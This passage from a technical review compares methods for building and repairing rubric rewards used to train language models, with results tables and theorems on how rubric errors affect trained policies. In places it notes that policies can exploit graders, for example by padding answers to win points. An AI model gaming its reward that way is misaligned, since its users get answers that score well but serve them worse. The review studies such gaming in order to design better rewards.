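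| Rubrics | Preference accuracy | 7B: BiGGen | 7B: AlpacaEval | 7B: Arena-Hard | 4B: BiGGen | 4B: AlpacaEval | 4B: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 68.11 | 28.93 | 53.52 | 76.49 | 39.95 | 72.01 |
| Unrepaired | 70.11 | 68.83 | 30.24 | 54.11 | 77.26 | 41.73 | 72.45 |
| TICK | 71.00 | 69.22 | 29.18 | 53.23 | 77.77 | 42.15 | 71.20 |
| RocketEval | 72.97 | 70.75 | 32.38 | 55.22 | 77.26 | 40.53 | 74.03 |
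| Chasing the Tail | 73.97 | 71.62 | 31.89 | 54.99 | 78.03 | 41.90 | 73.46 |
| RubricArmor | 77.09 | 72.05 | 33.64 | 56.60 | 78.67 | 42.43 | 75.62 |

For the 7-billion-parameter policy on BiGGen-Bench, the five methods rank in the same order as they do on preference accuracy, and each additional point of accuracy is associated with about half a point more on the benchmark. The methods don't follow this order in any of the other columns. For Qwen3-4B on AlpacaEval, RocketEval's rubrics produced the worst trained policy, although they ranked third on preference accuracy.

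The full results also include a 3-billion-parameter policy and uncorrected win rates, which makes 15 combinations of policy and measure. Ranking the methods by policy performance gives the same order as ranking them by preference accuracy in only two of the 15. A less strict test compares the methods two at a time. The rubrics with higher preference accuracy produced the better policy in 126 of these 150 comparisons.

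Most of this agreement comes from the larger differences in accuracy. RubricArmor, which is at least 3 points more accurate than the other methods, beat them in 58 of 60 comparisons. Differences of about one point predicted the better policy no better than chance. TICK, 0.9 points more accurate than the unrepaired rubrics, produced the better policy in 6 of 15 cases, and Chasing the Tail, 1 point more accurate than RocketEval, did so in 9 of 15.

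Repair helped the stronger policy, Qwen3-4B, less than the 7-billion-parameter policy on two of the three benchmarks. Compared with unrepaired rubrics, RubricArmor added 1.4 points for Qwen3-4B on BiGGen-Bench and 0.7 on AlpacaEval, while the 7-billion-parameter policy gained 3.2 and 3.4. On Arena-Hard, Qwen3-4B gained more, 3.2 points against 2.5. These results are too mixed to conclude that better rubrics stop mattering as policies improve.

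### How much can five methods prove?

The correlation between preference accuracy and the 7-billion-parameter policy's BiGGen score is about 0.95. But it is based on only five points, so a standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.4 to nearly 1. This column was also one of the 15 columns' closest matches to preference accuracy.

A second experiment reproduced only part of this result. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics on Trial*, compared the same four alternatives with another repair method of their own. The two papers share a first author. This time DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the rubrics, and the preference accuracies were 71.07, 71.64, 73.26, 76.01 and 79.24. The corresponding BiGGen scores for the 7-billion-parameter policy were 70.83, 70.50, 71.58, 71.70 and 71.61, so ranking the methods by accuracy and by policy score no longer gave the same order. More accurate rubrics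 still tended to produce the better policy, doing so in 130 of 150 comparisons.

The two papers also give a rough idea of the noise. Untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 68.11 on BiGGen-Bench in one and 68.98 in the other, with GPT-4.1 as the judge in both. The 0.87 difference is twice the gap between RubricArmor and Chasing the Tail in the table. Some of it may come from a setting that shifted every score in one paper equally, which wouldn't affect the ranking. But retraining a policy would add variation that these two scores don't include.

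GPT-4.1 judged all three benchmarks, so the 15 combinations are not independent tests. If it gives higher scores to a certain writing style, a policy that learns that style gains on all three. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller model in the same family, graded the answers both in training and in the tests of preference accuracy. A rubric could therefore do well on both measures partly because its criteria suit this family of models. RubricArmor's policies again had the highest averages on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult part of HealthBench, but GPT-4.1 judged those answers too.

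The researchers also calculated preference accuracy from rubrics for the test prompts but trained the policies on other rubrics, written for WildChat prompts. A method could write good rubrics for one set of prompts and mediocre ones for the other, so its measured accuracy may not reflect how useful its rubrics were for training.

Finally, the RubricArmor policies trained for fewer than 50 updates (2,000 prompts, 128 at a time, three passes). In the medical runs that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, the policy trained with a weak grader peaked at step 200 and then declined. The RubricArmor runs were too short to show whether repaired rubrics would prevent such a decline. The evidence that repaired rubrics discourage padding is only indirect. On AlpacaEval, Chasing the Tail's 7-billion-parameter policy scored slightly higher than RubricArmor's before the correction for length (39.99 against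 39.64) but lower after it (31.89 against 33.64).

### Splitting broad criteria into narrower ones

In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen and colleagues look for criteria that too many good answers meet, whereas RubricArmor looks for bad answers that score too well. The rubric writer sees eight sample answers, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro. If more than two of them meet a criterion, a model splits it into narrower ones. One filter then removes criteria that favor answers from a weak model over those from a stronger one, and another removes near-duplicates. Splitting stops after the filters reject 15 proposals. On JudgeBench, this increased the average rubric from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

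Shen and colleagues justify both the splitting and the filters with a bound on the chance of choosing the worse of two answers. Let $\mu_k$ measure how strongly criterion $k$ tends to favor the better answer, and let $\Sigma$ describe how much the criteria's errors vary and how far they coincide. The chance of a wrong choice is then at most $e^{-\Xi/2}$, where

$$\Xi = \frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma\, w}$$

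and $w$ holds the weights. If all $m$ criteria have the same weight, the same tendency $\mu$, the same error variance $\sigma^2$ and the same correlation $\rho$ between their errors, this becomes

$$\Xi = \frac{m\,\mu^2}{\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]}$$

If the criteria's errors are independent, going from 7 criteria to 20 nearly triples $\Xi$. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the same increase raises $\Xi$ by only 19%, and further criteria could add at most another 12% in total. New criteria therefore help mainly if they fail in different cases from the old ones. The best version of the method also gives less weight to criteria whose verdicts tend to coincide. The bound assumes that every criterion favors the better answer on average, so it gives no guarantee if a wrong criterion passes the filters.

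On JudgeBench, GPT-4o chose the better answer 55.6% of the time without a rubric, 42.9% with rubrics it wrote from the prompt alone and 73.3% with the refined rubrics. Much of the improvement seems to come from the sample answers. Accuracy was 62.3% when GPT-4o saw only its own answers while refining the rubrics and 72.4% when it saw only Gemini's. The rubric writer benefits from another model's knowledge, as with the reference answers in the experiments by Gunjal and colleagues.

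Shen and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 WildChat prompts. The refined rubrics produced the best policies in their comparison, with BiGGen scores of 82.8 for Qwen3-4B and 71.1 for Llama-3.1-8B. On HealthBench-Hard, Qwen3-4B gained 16.0 points on following instructions, 12.5 on completeness and 5.5 on accuracy. Both benchmarks score answers by criteria, so they may not capture losses in qualities such as conciseness.

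With the refined rubrics, Qwen3-4B's training reward also rose by 150% to 160%, compared with 10% to 20% for earlier methods. This difference is less impressive than it sounds, because each policy earned its reward on a different rubric and narrower criteria can lower the starting reward. For example, a rise from 0.25 to 0.65 on narrow criteria would be an increase of 160%, while a rise from 0.70 to 0.80 on broad ones would be an increase of 14%. The comparison does suggest that the refined rubrics left the policy more room to improve before the criteria saturated, which was one aim of splitting them.

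The method did less well when other researchers tested it. With all criteria weighted equally, its preference accuracy was 72.11% in the RubricArmor comparison and 71.55% in the *Rubrics on Trial* comparison, only 2.0 and 0.5 points above unrepaired rubrics. On safety questions, it was about 9 points worse than no repair in both, possibly because the best response to a dangerous request is often a short refusal, which may meet few detailed criteria. The equal weights put the method at some disadvantage, but adjusting them added only 3.3 points in the original tests with GPT-4o on JudgeBench. Neither paper trained a policy on these rubrics.

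### Testing whether a criterion makes answers better

A criterion can look sensible and still make answers worse. *Rubrics on Trial* tests whether models notice this by adding one such criterion to a sound rubric and asking a model which version is better. On HealthBench rubrics, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the sound version only 40% of the time, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite only 15%. The extra criterion may have made the rubric look more thorough. When the models compared answers written to satisfy each version, DeepSeek identified the sound rubric 91% of the time and Gemini 76%. This fits the RubricArmor finding that criticism without a concrete answer adds little.

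The method builds on this result. It starts with an empty rubric and proposes criteria one at a time. To test each one, a model writes an answer that meets it and every existing criterion, then edits the answer just enough to violate the new criterion. The same model, now shown only the prompt and the two answers, decides which is better.

A needless criterion can pass this test because the edit may delete useful content. Suppose the question is which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and the proposed criterion requires two reasoning steps. Deleting both steps leaves the answer unjustified, so it loses to the original. The method therefore adds a second test, in which a model writes the best answer it can while violating the criterion and then edits it to comply. One step is enough to justify 29, since it is the only option not divisible by 3. Splitting this step in two doesn't improve the answer,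 so the method rejects the criterion. A criterion enters the rubric only if it improves the answer in both tests.

Both tests contribute to the method's preference accuracy, which was 79.24% with both, 76.11% with only the first, and 77.25% with only the second. When the model compared the texts of the rubrics instead of answers, accuracy was 74.28%.

A theorem in the paper explains when comparing a few written answers can replace training a separate policy on each rubric. Suppose training produces a policy that always satisfies the rubric $r$ and otherwise stays as close as possible to the starting policy $\pi$. The trained policy is then

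$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x,\ y \text{ meets every criterion in } r)$$

The trained policy behaves like the starting policy with the non-compliant answers removed. If the answers that comply with rubric 1 are better on average than those that comply with rubric 2, training on rubric 1 will produce the better policy. A second theorem covers policies that comply only some of the time, under additional conditions.

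The theorem assumes that compliant answers keep their original proportions, unlike in actual training, so the policy never learns to prefer those that exploit the grader. It also assumes that answers judged compliant really meet the criteria, whereas a real policy can move toward answers that only appear to meet them. The theorem therefore describes the effect of a rubric's content better than the effect of prolonged optimization against it.

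In training, the method produced the best policy in 13 of 15 combinations, the same number as RubricArmor. Its 7-billion-parameter policy scored 2.8 points higher than Chasing the Tail's on length-corrected AlpacaEval but 0.1 points lower on BiGGen-Bench. With Qwen3-4B, it scored 0.2 points higher on both.

The papers don't show which of the two repair methods is better, because they used different main rubric writers and reported different results even for the same writer. On JudgeBench, unrepaired rubrics from DeepSeek-V4-Flash had an accuracy of 83.47% in one paper and 67.34% in the other, with the same grader. Different prompts or reasoning settings may explain this. The 16-point gap is larger than either method's improvement for that writer, which suggests that someone with weak rubrics should first try changing how the writer produces them.

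### Can another policy reuse a repaired rubric?

*MetaRubric* provides the only evidence here on whether a repaired rubric remains useful outside the training run that produced it. In this method, Fan and Yoon pause training at intervals and use the policy's own answers to find ambiguous criteria. For example, they might change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". They keep a revision only if it brings the grader into closer agreement with a panel of reference judges on separate answers and a reviewer confirms that the original requirement hasn't changed. They also give more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy often fails, but still weight essential criteria above optional ones.

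Other parts of the method change the grading. The grader scores whether an answer satisfies a criterion, whether it contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it, then gives credit equal to the lowest of the three scores. For open-ended tasks, a small model also tries to answer factual questions using only the policy's answer. If it succeeds, the reward increases.

Fan and Yoon's method changed 45.2% of the 10,448 physician-written HealthBench criteria at least once during training. The table shows how Qwen3-4B then scored on the accuracy part of HealthBench-Hard.

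| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.83 |
| GRPO with the original rubrics | 10.56 |
| Dr. GRPO with the original rubrics | 13.28 |
| Full MetaRubric method | 13.02 |
| New run with MetaRubric's final rubrics | 9.04 |

The full method scored 2.5 points higher than GRPO with the original rubrics. But a new policy trained only on the final rubrics barely improved, and did worse than one trained on the originals. A dental imaging benchmark showed the same pattern, with scores of 21.78 for the final rubrics, 23.18 for the originals and 26.35 for the full method. Fan and Yoon suggest that the sequence of revisions contributes to the method's gains, since requirements that suit a policy late in training may not suit one that is just starting.

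This is a reason to doubt that a rubric can be repaired once and reused, but it doesn't directly test methods such as RubricArmor. Fan and Yoon fitted the final weights to one policy's remaining mistakes, while RubricArmor doesn't use the policy at all. Fan and Yoon also trained each policy only once.

A limit that seems to come from the rubric may partly come from the training algorithm. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that, among other changes, doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. Switching to it without changing the rubrics raised the score slightly more than the full MetaRubric method did. With Qwen3-8B, however, MetaRubric scored slightly higher than Dr. GRPO (10.34 to 9.72).

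### Training a model to write better rubrics

Repairing every rubric separately takes many model calls per prompt. A model trained to write good rubrics could avoid most of those calls. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenRubrics*, assembled a large collection of prompts and rubrics for training such models. They generated the rubrics by contrasting answers, then filtered out those inconsistent with known preferences.

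Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, alternate between training the rubric writer and training the judge. Their method, Rubric-ARM, directly optimizes the judge's accuracy in choosing between two answers. The writer learns to produce rubrics that help the judge choose correctly, and the judge learns to use them.

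In later tests, the trained writers did worse than a general model that was simply given the prompt. In the RubricArmor comparison, preference accuracy was 68.46% for Rubric-ARM and 67.95% for the OpenRubrics writer, compared with 70.11% for unrepaired rubrics from Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. In the *Rubrics on Trial* comparison, the two trained writers scored 67.73% and 67.01%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 71.07%. Rubric-ARM did better than both general models on Chat-Hard, at about 78%, but far worse on safety questions.

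These tests don't show that training a writer is pointless. A fair test would compare the trained writers, which have 8 billion parameters, with the same models before training. The tests also replaced the judge that Rubric-ARM's writer had trained with, using GPT-4.1-mini to check each criterion. A writer can learn to rely on its judge to fill in what a criterion leaves unsaid, and then do worse with a different judge. Neither RubricArmor nor *Rubrics on Trial* trained policies on these writers' rubrics, so the rubrics' lower preference accuracy doesn't establish how useful they would be as rewards.

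### What additional criteria cost

Several of these methods make rubrics longer, and longer rubrics are harder to grade with. If the grader checks each criterion in a separate call, the number of calls rises in proportion to the number of criteria. In the RubricArmor training runs, each update used 128 prompts with eight answers each. With 5 criteria per prompt, an update would need 5,120 verdicts, and with 20 it would need 20,480.

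Checking all the criteria in a single call takes less compute, but it can change the verdicts. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this rubric interference, meaning that the verdict on one criterion depends on which others the grader sees with it. Sometimes just reordering the criteria reverses a verdict. The paper compares verdicts from separate calls with those from a single call on the same HealthBench answers, with at most ten criteria each.

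| Grader | Single verdicts that agree | Answers with every verdict the same |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.3% | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.9% | 22% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% | 34% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7% | 36% |

Small rates of disagreement add up over a long rubric. If each verdict independently has an 88.7% chance of staying the same, all nine verdicts on a nine-criterion rubric stay the same only 34% of the time. Random variation explains little of the disagreement, since graders gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when they repeated the same evaluation. Averaging several gradings of an answer with the same list would therefore not remove the effect.

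Adding a valid criterion could then do harm by changing the verdicts on existing criteria. How much this would affect training is unclear. Because GRPO compares answers within a group, the changes matter mainly when they affect some answers and not others. The comparison also shows only that the two ways of grading differ, not that separate verdicts are more accurate.

To make graders more consistent, the paper trains them to judge a whole list of criteria the same way they judge each criterion alone. On HealthBench, this raised agreement from 81.9% to 87.4% for Qwen3-8B but did not help Qwen3-32B, which went from 88.7% to 88.1%. On ResearchQA, where graders give scores from 0 to 4, agreement for Qwen3-32B rose from 72.0% to 88.0%. RubricArmor avoids this inconsistency by checking each criterion separately, which is practical because its rubrics are short.

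## What happens when the policy outgrows a fixed rubric?

As a policy improves, more of its answers meet the rubric's criteria, and a criterion that every answer meets no longer affects training. A policy can therefore outgrow even a rubric without mistakes. Researchers have tried to make better use of the existing criteria, to write rubrics that still distinguish between excellent answers, and to add new criteria during training.

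### Why a constant criterion cancels

In the four-answer example from earlier sections (ABC, ABD, ABCD and A), every answer meets criterion A. The table shows the rewards if the rubric writer drops A, triples its weight, or adds a criterion E that no answer meets.

| Rubric | ABC | ABD | ABCD | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D, equally weighted | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Without A | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
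| A with triple weight | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| With E added | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| **Advantage under all four rubrics** | 0.23 | 0.23 | 1.15 | −1.61 |

The advantages stay the same even though the rewards change, because subtracting the mean removes the constant amount that A or E contributes, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change of scale. Dr. GRPO, which skips the division, would still rank the answers the same way but make smaller updates. Tripling A's weight, for example, would shrink every difference from the mean by a third.

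A saturated criterion still protects what the policy has learned. If the policy later produced the answer BCD, that answer would lose the points for A, and GRPO would push the policy back toward A.

### Most criteria were inactive from the start

*RuACT* measured how often this happens while training Qwen3-4B on the medical questions from Gunjal and colleagues. Each observation covers one criterion and the group of eight answers to its prompt at one training step. Of 122,768 observations over 200 steps, 35.69% were saturated and 25.19% unreachable, so in 60.88% of them the criterion had no effect on the update. Three quarters of the groups had criteria of both kinds.

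The policy outgrew few of these criteria during training. The inactive share was about 60% early on and hardly changed, while the share of groups with at least one saturated criterion rose only from 88.75% to 91.48%. Many criteria were evidently too easy or too hard for this policy from the start, although a longer run might have saturated more of them.

The count also depends on the group size. If a policy meets a criterion 90% of the time, all eight answers will meet it in 43% of groups, and the criterion will look saturated in those groups. Larger groups would reveal some of these differences between answers. They would help less with unreachable criteria, since even 64 new answers per prompt included a success for only 21% of those criteria.

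### Teaching unreachable criteria and splitting saturated ones

The two kinds of inactive criteria need different remedies. When the researchers put an unreachable criterion into the prompt, the untrained model met it 91.25% of the time, compared with 1.13% without it. General advice in the prompt raised the rate only to 3.38%. The model could produce the missing content but rarely did so without seeing the criterion. Some of this success is trivial because a criterion can reveal the answer.

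The researchers asked an independent judge to score how well each answer met the saturated and unreachable criteria, from 0 to 1. The scores differed among the eight answers in a group for 71% of saturated criteria, but for only 29% of unreachable ones. A saturated criterion can therefore hide differences in quality that a narrower criterion might reward. But any difference in scores counted, however small, so the 71% may include some noise in the judge's scoring.

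RuACT uses unreachable criteria to guide training. It adds up to three of the most heavily weighted ones to the prompt, and a frozen copy of the policy writes an answer with their help. If this guided answer earns more reward than any of the eight ordinary ones, the policy is trained on the best ordinary answer, not the guided one. At each position in that answer, it learns to predict the next token as the copy would with the criteria in its prompt. The policy's own prompt doesn't include the criteria, so it has to learn to cover them unprompted.

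The guided answer has to score higher on the whole rubric because guidance on one criterion can make the rest of the answer worse. Only 44.86% of guided answers passed this test, and the share fell during training. In a version that used only the teacher, removing the test lowered the HealthBench score from 38.57 to 37.45.

For saturated criteria, another model proposes narrower "child" criteria. RuACT keeps up to three that some of the eight answers meet and others don't. The original criterion keeps half its weight, and the children share the other half. If the original weight is 4 and two children are kept, the original counts for 2 and each child for 1. The requirement's maximum weight stays the same, but answers can now score differently on it. The grader gave all eight answers the same verdict on 64.10% of the children it checked, so most proposals didn't help.

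The table shows average scores on four medical and scientific benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.21 | 52.79 |
| GRPO | 45.04 | 56.52 |
| GRPO with reweighted criteria | 45.27 | 57.28 |
| RuACT, teacher only | 46.29 | 57.59 |
| RuACT, splitting only | 46.98 | 57.34 |
| RuACT, both | 47.17 | 59.12 |

RuACT scored 2.1 points higher than GRPO with the smaller policy and 2.6 points higher with the larger one, and the gains were similar under a second judge. The researchers also tracked 931 criteria that were unreachable before training. After 200 steps, the policy trained with RuACT met 42.86% of them in at least one of eight unaided answers. Ordinary GRPO reached 35.02%, probably because the policy had learned related skills from other prompts.

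A simpler method, which discards groups in which all answers earn the same total reward and samples replacements, scored nearly as well as RuACT on the two medical benchmarks. It averaged 47.78, compared with 48.23 for RuACT and 45.59 for GRPO. The researchers trained each policy with a single random seed, so the 0.45-point gap between the simpler method and RuACT may be chance. All four benchmarks also score answers by rubric, and RuACT's policy wrote longer answers than GRPO's, so the scores could fail to reflect a decline in qualities that the rubrics don't list.

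### Giving more weight to what the policy can learn

Another approach keeps the criteria but changes their weights. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* that a criterion's weight normally reflects its importance, which may have little to do with how much the policy can currently learn from it. Their method, POW3R, gives more weight during training to criteria that distinguish between the policy's current answers, but evaluates the policy with the original human weights.

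*RuACT* based the reweighted version of GRPO in the table above on this idea. If a share $p$ of the answers meets a criterion, this version multiplies that criterion's weight by $1 + 2p(1-p)$. The factor is 1.5 if half the answers meet the criterion, 1.22 if seven of eight do, and 1 if all or none do. A criterion with weight 3.5 that half the answers meet would then count for 5.25, more than the 4.88 for a criterion with weight 4 that seven of eight meet. The reward temporarily departs from the intended priorities, and the factors change as the policy learns.

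Tyagi and colleagues compared POW3R with ordinary GRPO across three base models and two datasets, and POW3R did better in 24 of 30 comparisons. It also reached the same plateau in 2.5 to 4 times fewer training steps. Reweighting seems to help the policy reach a rubric's limit sooner, but there is less evidence that it raises the limit, and it can't reactivate an inactive criterion.

In an independent test, *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) found that POW3R scored about 0.9 points higher than GRPO on average. The paper's own method gained another 0.8 points. This method borrows from the statistics of exam design and uses a criterion's wording to predict how difficult the criterion is and how sharply it separates answers. Policies trained with it also wrote shorter answers than those trained with ordinary GRPO, so in this case better scores didn't depend on extra length.

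### Why errors among the best answers matter most

Reweighting and splitting start from criteria that someone has already written. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) conclude that a rubric's mistakes in ranking the best answers do the most damage, and that these mistakes explain why the policy's true quality can fall while its reward rises.

Their argument starts from the usual training objective, which balances reward against distance from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

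$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The best possible policy under this objective is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

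Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. The answers with the highest rewards soon dominate, so the accuracy of those rewards matters most.

Suppose the starting policy gives five answers equally often, with true qualities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so its average true quality is 0.5. An accurate rubric assigns these values as rewards. A second rubric swaps the rewards of the two worst answers, and a third swaps those of the two best. The table shows the average true quality of the optimal policy under each rubric.

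| Rubric | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Two worst answers swapped | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Two best answers swapped | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

With a strong penalty ($\beta = 1$), both mistakes are almost harmless. With $\beta = 0.2$, a policy trained on the accurate rubric gives the best answer 64% of the time and the worst only 1%, so swapping the best two does about 20 times as much harm as swapping the worst two. Weakening the penalty further helps little if the rubric swaps the best two, because the policy increasingly gives the second-best answer.

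The theorem in *Chasing the Tail* generalizes this example to a continuous range of answers. Let $q(s)$ be the true quality of the answers that receive reward $s$. The average true quality after training is a weighted average of $q$:

$$\int_0^1 \omega(s)\, q(s)\, ds, \qquad \omega(s) = \frac{e^{s/\beta}}{Z}$$

The constant $Z = \beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)$ makes the weights add up to 1. Because $\omega$ grows exponentially, answers with rewards near 1 get the most weight. The distance from the starting policy doesn't depend on $q$, so the theorem compares accurate and faulty rubrics at the same distance.

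The result depends on several assumptions:

- Training reaches the exact optimum of the objective.
- Quality is an answer's percentile among the starting policy's answers, so it is spread evenly between 0 and 1.
- The rewards have the same even spread, so a faulty rubric can put answers in the wrong order but can't give them tied scores.
- The reward depends only on true quality, so two equally good answers always earn the same reward.

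The third assumption excludes saturation, although the formula for the optimal policy still applies when answers tie. In the example with $\beta = 0.2$, suppose the rubric gives both of the best answers a reward of 0.8. Average quality is then 0.74, roughly halfway between the accurate rubric's 0.79 and the 0.71 that results from swapping the two answers. A rubric that gives excellent and very good answers the same reward therefore lowers average quality, but by less than one that ranks them in the wrong order.

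The last assumption is harder to accept, because real rubric rewards often depend on features such as length that have little to do with quality. If longer answers earn more points, the policy can exploit this by writing longer answers than it originally did, which the theorem doesn't cover.

Zhang and colleagues also calculated how much of the ranking has to be right. If the reward ranks only the top 10% of answers correctly, the policy can still come close to the best possible result at a moderate distance from its starting point. If the reward reverses the top answers, the policy may improve at first but gets worse as it moves further away.

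### Contrasting excellent answers

A rubric writer can't easily get excellent answers from the starting policy, because they are by definition rare. Zhang and colleagues therefore use answers from stronger models. GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the prompt alone. The current rubric then scores a pool of candidate answers, and GPT-4.1 compares the top two and revises the criteria to capture the difference. Repeating this process focuses the revisions on answers that the rubric already rates highly.

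In one example, a girl has symptoms of a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes. Two answers by Gemini 2.5 Pro both gave the correct diagnosis, called it an emergency and recommended antibiotics, and each scored 18 out of 20 on the first rubric. Only one answer recommended urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. The revised rubric included a criterion for this, among other changes, and the answers scored 25 and 22 out of 27 on it.

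The researchers varied the answers that GPT-4.1 compared, using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for "good" answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro for "great" ones. They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the resulting rubrics. GPT-4.1 judged how often each policy's answers beat those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. The last two columns show how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 about pairs of answers from Qwen3-8B and from Qwen3-8B-Base.

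| Answers compared while revising | Health: win rate | HealthBench | Finance: win rate | Agreement, stronger model's answers | Agreement, base model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 30.0 | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 22.4% | 29.1 | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 26.5% | 31.6 | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 31.4% | 33.5 | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
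| Four great pairs, from 16 models | 34.4% | 35.1 | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

The rows for one pair fit the theory best. Comparing great answers raised agreement on the stronger model's answers by 5.5 points but on the base model's by only 0.5. Comparing good answers raised both by just under 2 points and produced a worse policy. In longer runs, policies trained on the first rubrics or on rubrics revised once peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained on rubrics revised repeatedly using varied answers also declined, but much later.

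The results don't all follow the theory. Using answers from 16 models produced the best policies, although agreement on the stronger model's answers was slightly lower than with four pairs from one model. Great answers also contain more correct facts, so they may have improved the rubrics the way reference answers did in earlier experiments, regardless of how accurately the rubrics ranked the best answers. Ties counted as errors, so agreement below 50% doesn't mean the rubrics were worse than guessing, and some of the improvement may come from longer rubrics that produce fewer ties.

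Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 both write the rubrics and judge the results, so that disagreement between writer and judge wouldn't obscure the effect of the revisions. The win rates therefore measure how well the rubrics convey GPT-4.1's preferences. The 5-point gain on HealthBench, which uses physicians' criteria, is better evidence that the answers improved by another standard.

All these revisions, like the repairs in *RubricArmor*, take place before training, so the finished rubric can't adapt to behavior the policy develops later.

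### Adding criteria while the policy trains

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that looks for missing criteria at every training step. For each prompt, the method compares eight answers from the current policy with eight from an earlier version. OpenAI's o3-mini lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns the important ones into weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, the method adds about eight criteria to the human-written rubric.

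One prompt asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility gets the same score as one that usefully adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Comparing the two answers reveals this difference.

Rezaei and colleagues support their method with a bound on the harm that missing criteria can do. Let $g_U$ be the training update under a complete rubric and $g_R$ the update under the actual one, before GRPO's normalization. If the criteria in the actual rubric are correct and have the right weights, then

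$$\|g_U - g_R\| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2}\;\sum_{k\ \text{missing}} |w_k|$$

The square root measures how strongly the answers' probabilities respond to changes in the policy's parameters $\theta$. The error is at most this quantity multiplied by the total weight of the missing criteria, so adding a missing criterion tightens the bound. The actual error may be much smaller, and it is zero if every answer meets the missing criteria. The bound doesn't include the error that adding a wrong criterion would introduce.

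The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general prompts with human-written rubrics and tested it on other prompts.

| Rubrics used in training | Score on human rubrics | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Fixed, written by o3-mini | 58.8 | 39.5 | 28.2 | 51.5 |
| Fixed, written by people | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
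| Human, plus criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| Human, plus criteria from comparisons | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

Adding criteria from comparisons produced a better policy than the fixed human rubrics on every measure. Correcting for length reduces the 8.6-point gain on AlpacaEval to 2.4 points, so longer answers probably account for much of the gain. Still, the fixed human rubrics led to no improvement on the corrected measure. On the human rubrics, criteria that o3-mini derived from single answers helped almost as much as criteria from comparisons, which suggests that most of that gain comes from having extra criteria. The comparisons made a larger difference on Arena-Hard.

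Some of the new criteria discouraged gaming, for example by requiring that answers not list too many things. The policy may show such faults only after training begins.

DR Tulu, a system for training models to do research, also updates its rubrics as the policy changes. In *LLM-as-a-Tutor*, Kim, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested a DR Tulu-based method that adds criteria aimed at the policy's current weaknesses. With the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 as the policy, this method averaged 51.04 on three instruction-following benchmarks, compared with 50.51 for fixed rubrics and 49.12 before training. The half-point gain over fixed rubrics is small, and the reported margins of error account for variation between repeated evaluations but not between repeated training runs.

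Kim and colleagues argue that new criteria can't help if a prompt is so easy that all the answers are equally good. They therefore make the prompt harder. When a tutor model finds no difference in quality between two of the policy's answers, it adds a requirement to the prompt and matching criteria to the rubric. This raised the average benchmark score to 51.96. The benchmarks consist largely of prompts with many requirements, so training on such prompts may have helped more here than it would on other benchmarks.

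### Training the policy and the rubric writer together

*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains the rubric writer along with the policy. Both start from the same model, but each has its own additional weights. At each step, the policy writes several answers, the rubric writer produces several rubrics, and DeepSeek-V3.2 grades every answer with every rubric. The policy's reward is its average score across the rubrics.

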